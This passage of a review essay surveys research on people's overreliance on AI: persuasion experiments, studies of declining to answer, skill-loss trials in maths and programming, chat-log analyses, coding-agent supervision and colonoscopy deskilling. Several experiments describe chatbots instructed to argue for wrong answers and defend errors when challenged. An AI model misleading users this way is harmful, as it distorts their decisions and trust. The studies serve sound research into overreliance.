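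The researchers then repeated the test with a final question on which the student would be harder to persuade. The student had answered it correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 38% of students and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback after each question, the figures were 67% and 21%.

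So the assumption is reasonable when people never learn whether the AI was right, which is common in everyday use. When they do find out, many abandon a bad AI, so access to it would do less damage than the formula predicts. Both results come from undergraduates talking to an assistant instructed to persuade them, so the percentages themselves may not carry over to ordinary chatbots.

Research on complacency suggests that people might also follow the AI more blindly as it improves. That would hardly change the conclusion for a very reliable AI. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people failed every puzzle on which it was wrong, they would still solve 0.9 × 71.0% = 63.9% of the puzzles, well above 45.8%.

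Other assumptions matter more. Shaw and Nave placed the chatbot's errors at random, but a real chatbot's errors may cluster on certain kinds of question. Access does little harm if the errors fall on questions people would have got wrong anyway, and more if they fall on questions people find easy. The calculation also treats every error as equally bad and leaves out the time the AI saves and any effect on skill.

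The break-even point applies to one kind of question at a time, so a chatbot that is well above it on general trivia may still be below it on visa rules.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people admit ignorance, which is sometimes the best response to a question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people that option in five experiments. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Text on the internet seldom mentions such details, so a language model trained on it is likely to make them up. The model used in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time.

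In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers from the same model. This time the shares were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

A later experiment asked people how confident they were in each answer. When no money was at stake, average confidence rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it. But over the three larger experiments, people without AI or pay answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while people with AI answered only 9.2% correctly. The AI group attempted more questions and still got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers people would otherwise have given.

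People seem to have copied the AI almost completely. Of the 18 stored answers, three for each question, one was acceptable under the researchers' marking scheme (a green turtle) and another was partly right (a white uniform, but with blue trim instead of red). Someone who copied every answer would therefore score between 6% and 11%, depending on how strictly the coders marked, and the actual score was 9.2%.

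Asking the AI and repeating its answer was reasonable given what the participants knew, especially when there was no penalty for a wrong answer. Nobody told them how they were doing, and people who have used a chatbot for film trivia have probably found it right most of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI here can't be sensible delegation because its advice was usually wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Their rise in confidence is harder to defend, although it too would be sensible if the AI were usually right about such things.

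In the three larger experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. This gave them a reason to answer only when they thought they were more likely right than wrong. Payment led people to ask the AI less often, 4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44 in one experiment and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in another. It also raised the accuracy of people with AI, for example from 11% to 16%. But paid participants with AI still declined only 2% to 8% of the questions, compared with 21% to 41% for paid participants without it.

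In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared next to every question without anyone asking for it, much as an AI summary appears in a search engine. The effect was just as large. The share of questions that people declined fell from 35% to 1% without pay, and from 39% to 7% with pay. The paid group with AI answered 14% of the questions correctly and 79% incorrectly, which works out to a loss of about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for the paid group without AI.

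Ten cents is a small payment, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger stakes, or a threat to someone's reputation, might reduce overreliance more. The theory that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit predicts the same, and payment changed behaviour in the expected direction both in this study and in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Neither team offered enough money to show whether overreliance would nearly disappear. Their results are good evidence about how people handle casual questions, but weaker evidence about decisions such as choosing a mortgage or a medical dose.

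### Newer models and unplanned errors

Newer models answered many of the film questions correctly. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all six questions. By the paper's marking scheme, the answers it prints from ChatGPT and Gemini were acceptable on five of the six. All three models were wrong about which vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. ChatGPT's answer was a scooter, Gemini's was that she had no car of her own, and Claude's was the wrong model of Toyota.

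With either of the first two models, participants would almost certainly have scored higher with AI than without. The fall in accuracy therefore reflects the choice of a weak model and hard questions, and is weak evidence of how AI affects accuracy in general. Participants also stopped answering "I don't know", and a better model would not obviously change that behavior, though it would change how much the behavior matters. If the AI is right five times in six, a person who follows it and never declines to answer will get most questions right and about one in six wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an AI that is usually right.

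Shaw and Nave's results depend less on the quality of the model, because hidden instructions, rather than any weakness in GPT-4o, caused the wrong answers. A better model with the same instructions would presumably mislead people at least as well. How often people encounter such errors has changed since the study, and so has the value of *p* in the break-even calculation.

In some experiments, the AI makes its own mistakes and researchers don't plant any. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies and lists how the errors got into each. In one of them, Bean and colleagues gave members of the public ten medical scenarios and let them consult a language model, whose errors were its own. On their own, the models identified the relevant conditions and chose the right course of action more often than the people they were helping.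 Those people did no better than others who used whatever sources they normally would. The problem can therefore appear even when researchers don't plant errors, but the study isn't clear evidence of overreliance, because people may have rejected good advice or described the case badly.

In another experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had people research consumer products with either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. According to *The Decision to Verify*, the AI group tended to accept the first answer they got, even on difficult tasks where their accuracy was low. The task resembled everyday shopping, and people behaved much as they did in experiments with planted errors.

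Blanchard and colleagues also point out that most studies record whether people relied on a wrong answer, but few record whether they doubted it or tried to check it. Marcoccia and colleagues, for instance, didn't record whether participants looked up the films elsewhere.

### Copying, pasting and arguing back

Liu and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's answers and logged the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people who used it. In a quiz, participants ranked 15 items by how useful each would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert, while the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, defended a wrong ranking. Its summary of a 700-word science article contained 11 errors, and its advice for a trip to Copenhagen contained 20, such as false admission prices. Participants had 15 minutes for each task.

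The researchers cut the logs into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar segments. They then looked for groups that came mostly from people whose finished work contained either many errors or few, and found five patterns.

| What the researchers looked at | People who accepted more errors | People who accepted fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
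| Reading the task (article, trip) | No comparable pattern | Read the task closely near the start |
| Returning to the chatbot (survival ranking) | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer once, then did the ranking alone |
| Editing (article) | Scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text | Placed the cursor carefully and changed single words or phrases |
| Hesitating (survival ranking) | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No comparable pattern |

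The first four patterns fit the idea that people accept errors because they put little thought into the answer, but they are only correlations. Someone who is short of time or doesn't care about the task will both paste more and catch fewer errors. Each pattern also appeared in only one or two of the tasks. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance from behaviour, so a company could not yet use logs of this behaviour to spot careless employees.

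The hesitation pattern came from only nine people, but it doesn't fit the idea that people accept answers without thinking. These participants noticed that something was wrong and challenged the chatbot. One asked how its advice could be right when there is no air on the moon. Another reported discussing a disagreement with it and wrote that "it convinced me". In Shaw and Nave's theory, this would not count as surrender because the participants scrutinised the answer, even though they still ended up wrong.

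Part of the reason is that the chatbot was, by design, instructed to stand by its errors when challenged. The same questions would have been more useful with a chatbot that admitted its mistakes. But participants also took their doubts about the chatbot's answers back to the chatbot, although they had a search engine on the same screen.

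## Experiments that take the AI away

Withdrawal experiments can show whether AI leaves people less able to work alone. Some participants practise with AI, and then everyone takes the final test without it. Experiments with planted errors can't show this, because they test people who still have the AI.

The final test without the AI matters because an AI can improve people's work without teaching them anything. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which generative AI helped people write better performance reviews and welcome emails. The improvement disappeared when the same people went on to do other tasks without the AI.

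Comparing students' homework with their exam results is a poor substitute for an experiment that takes the AI away. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the AI may not explain the difference.

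Even in a good experiment, a low score after using AI can mean either that people learned less or that they lost skill they already had. Suppose everyone would score 50 before practising, and those who practise alone reach 60. If the AI users reach 55, they have learned less than the others, but if they drop to 45, they have lost skill. Most of these experiments teach something new or have no comparable test beforehand, so they mainly measure how much less the AI users learned.

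### Mathematics in a Turkish high school

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested AI tutors with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. They circulated the results in 2024 and published them in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions. In every session, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

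The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some had only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and never the full answer. The scores below are adjusted for students' earlier marks.

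| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 5 percentage points. The laptops are unlikely to have caused the lower exam scores, since the GPT Tutor classes had them too.

Wrong answers don't seem to be the main reason either, although GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for an answer. Its logical errors lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on scores for the matching exam problems. Students were about as likely to be misled by its arithmetic errors as by its logical ones, though the arithmetic errors should have been easier to spot. Their most common request was for the answer. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students copied answers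 and so missed the practice. If they are right, a more accurate chatbot would raise practice scores without fixing the problem.

Students who used GPT Tutor avoided the harm but did no better in the exam than students with textbooks. A school moratorium would therefore not have detectably lowered their scores on this exam. GPT Tutor had both correct solutions and instructions to give hints, so the experiment can't separate their effects, though the evidence on copying suggests that the hints mattered more.

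Students with GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin studied 52 programmers, mostly professionals or freelancers, who were learning Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution, and all of them could search the web. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

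The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference is large by either figure, and it runs against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance.

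The gap was widest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI had run into more errors while working, typically three compared with one for those using AI, and they could fix some of those errors only by understanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin suggest that solving these problems taught them what the quiz tested.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

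| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
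| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as programmers without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. These groups are small, and people chose how to use the AI. Programmers who understood Trio quickly may have been the ones who felt able to ask only about concepts, so the table doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects learning.

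People who retyped the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it but did no better on the quiz, which suggests that thinking about the code matters more than typing it.

Keeping the comparison group from using AI was also hard. In an early pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to confirm compliance. Online experiments without such checks may understate the effect of AI, because some of their "no AI" participants are using it.

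### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) also recorded whether people gave up. They are a different team from the one that logged clicks and pasting. In their first experiment, 354 people recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had already been given the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The sidebar then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

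The true gap is probably smaller. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a standard that AI users could meet by copying. Together with an attention check, this removed only 3% of the AI group but 26% of the group without AI, which therefore lost many of its weakest members.

They fixed this in a second experiment with 667 people, using three easy problems beforehand to decide whom to leave out. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the other group 77%. The AI group also skipped 10% of them, compared with 7% for the other group, but that difference could be chance. A third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. Among the 168 people in the analysis, those who had used AI solved 76% of the questions and skipped 8%, while the rest solved 89% and skipped 1%.

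Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so extra skipping could explain up to about half of the gap in each experiment. The score therefore reflects effort as well as skill. Participants had little reason to try, because their pay was fixed and they knew wrong answers carried no penalty.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The 12% who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%. Access to an AI they didn't use is unlikely to have improved their fractions, so they were probably stronger or more motivated to begin with. The difference between the other two groups may have a similar cause.

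The easy problems at the start offer a partial check. People who asked for answers solved 11 percentage points fewer problems at the end than at the start, while people without AI stayed level. Those who asked for answers also skipped 11 points more, so their share of wrong answers didn't change. They may have given up on problems they could have solved, rather than lost the ability to solve them. Some of the extra skipping may also come from tiredness or harder problems, since people without AI skipped 6 points more.

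Grace Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they can do. The results fit both ideas, but the experiments did not test either.

### What the brain recordings show

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues had people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brains' electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). The researchers used the recordings to estimate connectivity, or how closely activity in different parts of the brain was linked, and found that it was weakest in the ChatGPT group. The experiment can't show that AI damages thinking, although it is often cited as evidence of that.

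This shows that the brain works differently when a person writes with ChatGPT, as one would expect. Someone who adds up a bill with a calculator would presumably show less brain activity related to arithmetic, without having forgotten how to add. Low connectivity doesn't measure how well a person did a task or what they could do if they tried. Kosmyna told IBM, "We weren't looking at intelligence."

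The fourth session came closer to a withdrawal test. Kosmyna's team asked people who had used ChatGPT for three sessions to write without it, and gave ChatGPT to people who had been writing unaided. The former ChatGPT users remained less engaged than the unaided writers had been. But *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that only 18 of the original 54 participants took part. Only some of them switched from ChatGPT to no tools. Those who did were writing unaided for the first time in the experiment, while the people who had started without tools had done it three times, so the former ChatGPT users' recordings could reflect a lack of practice at the task rather than a lasting change.

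Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in a comment on the paper that its results allow a more conservative reading. The paper's term "cognitive debt" implies a cost that builds up over time, but a study this small can at most give reason to look for one.

### Trials in which AI users learned more

Ordinary ChatGPT can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use any AI they liked, and about two-thirds of them used the ChatGPT account provided. The other half could search the web and read the same introductory text. Supervisors watched both groups.

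In a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed AI answered 63% of the questions correctly, compared with 56% for the rest. About a week later, they were still ahead on a new test, by 55% to 50%. Each difference is about 0.27 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary from person to person). In the second session, when nobody had AI, graders also gave the AI group's essays higher marks for style and for answering the question, although the difference in overall quality could be due to chance.

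Students in the AI group were about 13 percentage points more likely to cheat during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for up to a third of their advantage. The rest probably came from how they spent their time. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, but students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and looking things up. They most often asked ChatGPT to explain a concept.

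The researchers also compared students who used AI to explain things with those who had it do the writing. A week later, the explanation group was 0.29 standard deviations ahead of students without AI and the writing group was 0.19 ahead, but neither gap is clearly different from zero. The comparison also depends on who sorts the conversations. In a later version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, an AI placed 18 students in one group of users, while a research assistant placed only 7 in it.

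Other trials have found gains with AI that teachers or researchers had set up for learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested 274 people on mathematics. Those who saw worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for people who had no help. People who saw solutions written by human tutors improved slightly less than the ChatGPT group, but that difference could be due to chance. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor in Schools Can Improve Learning Outcomes* (2024), a trial in four high-school classes, students learning English did interactive homework with GPT-4 instead of their usual homework, and learned more.

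In a trial in Taiwan, Chung and colleagues found that students new to the programming language Python learned more when an AI tutor matched the order of problems to each student. The Hechinger Report explains that every student in the trial had the same AI tutor, so the result supports a personalised order of problems but can't show whether students would have learned more or less without AI.

Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments, in which AI improved later unaided scores by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. This is a reason to doubt that AI generally harms learning. However, according to the later version of the paper, the average includes only studies of students, so it omits the unfavourable results from the programmers who learned Trio and the online participants who solved fractions.

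### Doing the step that the test asks for

The results vary less mysteriously once the test is compared with what the AI did during practice.

| Experiment | What the final test required | What the AI did during practice | Effect on unaided score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Solving maths problems | Mostly supplied solutions | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Solving maths problems | Gave hints | About 0 |
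| Shen and Tamkin | Understanding code and finding faults in it | Wrote and repaired code, or explained it | −0.74 |
| Grace Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Solving fractions | Mostly supplied answers | −0.20 |
| Contractor and Reyes, one week later | Knowing facts and concepts | Mostly explained concepts, sometimes wrote text | +0.27 |

AI does most harm when it takes over the step that the learner will later have to do alone. A student who copies the solution to an equation doesn't practise solving it. Someone who has ChatGPT draft some of an essay on gene editing may still learn about gene editing, especially if they spend the time they save reading about it, but they might do badly in a test of essay planning.

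Whether using AI is harmful depends partly on what the person is trying to learn. A biologist who has AI write the code for a chart loses practice at coding, which may not matter to them, but a trainee programmer who does the same could miss the most useful part of the exercise.

This explanation fits most of the evidence, but few of these experiments tested it directly. Bastani and colleagues came closest because they decided which classes got solutions and which got hints, while people in the other trials chose how to use the AI. The explanation also doesn't account for the Middlebury trial, where students spent less time writing but wrote better a week later. Perhaps they learned from reading the AI's prose, or understood the subject better. Doing a step yourself is probably a good way to learn it, but people can also learn from a good example.

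The time people spend matters too. The Middlebury students had little else to do in the laboratory, so AI didn't shorten their studying. Contractor and Reyes warn that students elsewhere may use AI to finish sooner, and the gain could then disappear. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* found this pattern in records of online maths work, where students sped up on problems that AI could solve, but only when unsupervised.

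### What a test an hour later cannot show

All three experiments that found harm tested people on the same day, usually within minutes. A student who does badly straight after losing a chatbot may be annoyed or out of rhythm, and may recover by the next morning. The harm could also grow if the student copies answers every day for a year. Grace Liu and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which of these would happen.

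The few longer trials had mixed results. The Middlebury students kept most of their advantage for a week. Contractor and Reyes cite gains of 0.41 standard deviations in two other trials, one that tested people on cover letters after a day and one on modifying code after a week. But Grace Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting drop in performance.

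Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks. Those whose practice made them recall the material at intervals did better at the end than those who studied with AI however they liked. This suggests that students still benefit over a longer period from recalling material themselves. But all the students began with the same AI-assisted session, so the trial can't show whether that session did lasting good or harm.

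A direct test of deskilling would randomly assign half of a group of already skilled people to use AI for months, then test everyone without it more than once. The repeated tests would show whether a lost skill comes back with practice. None of these experiments does this. An observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies comes closer, because they already had the skill and used AI routinely, but they were not randomly assigned to use it.

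Shen and Tamkin's participants used a chat assistant that responded only when prompted, and some spent several minutes working out what to ask, which may have helped them learn. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with newer AI agents that write and run code with little human involvement. That seems likely for someone learning to code, but their experiment did not test it.

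## How reliance changes with use: records, field studies and surveys

A person who uses AI every day may learn which answers to doubt, or may get used to not checking. Most of the experiments lasted about an hour, which is too short to show which happens. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how repeated conversations with a chatbot affect people, cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults said they used AI daily.

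People can check fewer answers and still overrely less if they learn where the AI tends to fail. Suppose a new user checks 50 of 100 answers at random and catches 5 of the 10 wrong ones. A year later, the same user checks only 20 of 100 answers but knows which kinds are likely to be wrong, and catches 8 of the 10 errors. A user who checked 20 at random would catch only 2. Researchers can tell these two users apart only if they know which answers were wrong, and in studies of everyday use they seldom do.

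### How often people question an answer

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines the largest set of records, 489,283 exchanges that each pair an AI's answer with the user's next message. The exchanges come from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, and WildChat, whose users agreed to have their ChatGPT conversations collected. In 368,644 of the exchanges, the AI made a checkable claim and the user's reply engaged with it.

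A language model labelled a reply as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?"), and as challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction. Users who carried on counted as accepting the answer. By this measure, users visibly checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers and accepted the rest.

The 71.3% they accepted is not an overreliance rate, because nobody established which answers were wrong. Some of the challenges may also have been mistaken.

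The records also miss private checking. A user who checks an answer on an official website counts as accepting it if they find it is right and ask the next question, but leaves no reply to count if they find it is wrong and close the chat. The last answer in a conversation is also left out if the user never responds to it, although it may be the one they act on. The true rate of checking is therefore hard to estimate. On the other hand, people may be especially keen to share conversations in which they caught the AI making a mistake. The recorded rate was indeed higher in ShareChat (30.3%) than in WildChat (25.2%), though the two collections also cover different AI systems.

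The labels seem fairly reliable. One human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but did not look for checks and challenges that the model had missed.

Users often had little to check the AI's answers against. While 31.9% of the answers mentioned an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", only 1.33% included a web address, a ratio of about 24 to 1. The search software overcounted mentions of authority, and after correcting for this with a small audit, Biswas and Lin put the ratio nearer 16 to 1. The saved records may also lack links that users saw on screen. Even so, a phrase like "according to official guidelines" can make an answer seem more reliable without making it easier to check.

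The wording of an answer made little difference to what users did next. When the AI expressed uncertainty, the odds that a user would check the answer rather than accept it were about 10% higher. This small effect fits the idea that people are more confident in an answer when the AI sounds confident. Biswas and Lin could predict a user's reaction from the features of the answer only slightly better than chance. Knowing the topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation helped a little more.

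The form of the output may also affect reliance. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January. When Claude produced something finished, such as a document or an app, users gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Perhaps polished work looks as if it needs no checking. But users may also have tested apps by running them, which the conversations would not show.

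### Why scrutiny clusters in certain conversations

Biswas and Lin looked separately at 18,847 conversations with at least five answers that counted. In the most sceptical tenth, users questioned about 71% of the answers or more, so the average of 28.7% doesn't describe a typical user. Requests for technical help were the most likely to fall in this tenth (14.0% of them did), while requests for writing help were much less likely to (5.2%). This is unsurprising, since a programmer soon finds out if code doesn't run, while a draft email has no single right answer.

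Little of the clustering seems to come from users catching one error and becoming suspicious of the next answer. Users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one, but that comparison mixes sceptical conversations with trusting ones. When Biswas and Lin compared each conversation only with itself, the effect almost disappeared, and even in the longest conversations it was only about 4 points.

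They also shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation. In the real order, users were 24.6 percentage points more likely to challenge an answer if they had challenged the previous one than if they had accepted it. After shuffling, the difference was still 18.3 points. So about three-quarters of the pattern arises because some conversations contain many challenges throughout, and only about a quarter depends on the order of the replies.

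The records don't show why those conversations are different. The user may be careful by nature, or the AI may keep getting the same thing wrong. Topic, AI model and conversation length explain little of the difference. Biswas and Lin did not follow people from one conversation to the next, so they can't say whether anyone became more or less sceptical with experience.

### How experienced users supervise coding agents

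Records of coding agents do allow a comparison between new and experienced users. These agents edit files and run commands for a programmer instead of only suggesting code. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before each action unless the user switches on automatic approval.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

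Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. New users approve every step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a news site, reported the same figures under a heading saying experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91% of turns still ran without an interruption.

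Neither figure measures how carefully people checked the agent's work. A new user can click "approve" fifty times without reading anything, and an experienced user can leave the agent alone and then test the finished program thoroughly. People also interrupt for reasons other than catching errors. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users were supplying missing technical information or corrections, and in another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

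The comparison has other weaknesses. Experienced users may interrupt more often because they set harder tasks, and may approve less often because they have since changed a default setting they disliked. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it, and programmers who found it unreliable may have stopped long before then.

Anthropic's *Economic Index report* (2026) found that, in ordinary chats, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task and more likely to refine the work with Claude over several rounds. Their conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, or about 3 points more often on the same kinds of task. But Claude judged success by reading the conversation, so a conversation with an error that neither Claude nor the user noticed would count as a success.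 As Anthropic acknowledges, early users may be more technically skilled, and dissatisfied ones will have left.

Knowledge of the subject may matter more than experience with an AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert in the task, compared with about 5 for a novice. Yet sessions with users of at least intermediate knowledge succeeded, with firm evidence such as passed tests, 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

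So people who hand more work to an AI do not necessarily overrely on it, and may just know what to ask for. The size of the difference is uncertain because Claude also judged how expert the users were, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. People whose sessions went well may therefore have looked more expert.

Programming may also be unusually good at teaching people when to doubt an AI. In experiments, people who found out the right answers became much less willing to follow an AI that was always wrong. A programmer gets similar feedback whenever a test fails, but people who ask a chatbot about medicine or law often get none.

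### Doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence that skilled people may get worse after using AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. This AI is not generative, but the study is relevant to whether relying on an AI can weaken a skill.

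The clinics switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could see how the doctors did without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

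However, other things changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 of the study's examinations after the AI arrived and 795 before. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a fall, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination.

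The results also varied widely between clinics. The last two columns below follow from the patient counts in the paper.

| Clinic | Patients with an adenoma, before AI | After AI arrived, on days without it | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The two clinics that started with the highest rates had by far the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. But if that were the whole explanation, clinics with unusually low rates should have improved, and neither of the lower two did. So regression to the mean probably explains some of the fall, but not all of it.

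In the same three months, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was more than on days without it but no more than before it was introduced. In earlier randomised trials, such systems had raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If the patients had been the same and only unaided skill had declined, we would expect detection with AI to return at least to its old level. It didn't, which suggests that the patients or the workload had changed, though the doctors may also have become less attentive whether the AI was on or off.

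Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from these figures. They suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because the doctors working without it were performing worse than usual. This could be true, but only if using AI caused the fall.

Even if it did, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors had each carried out more than 2,000 colonoscopies and still worked without AI in nearly half of the later examinations, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. A lapse of attention could harm patients just as much as a loss of skill, but it might be much easier to reverse.

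*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill after using AI. A Norwegian trial has since tested the question differently. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian team counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Such polyps are quicker to record than adenomas, which need a laboratory test to identify.

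| Doctors in the Norwegian trial | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After losing it, neither group did clearly better or worse than at the start. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse. Allowing for chance, their results are consistent with a fall of up to about 5 points, so a small loss of skill is possible, but a large and lasting one is less likely.

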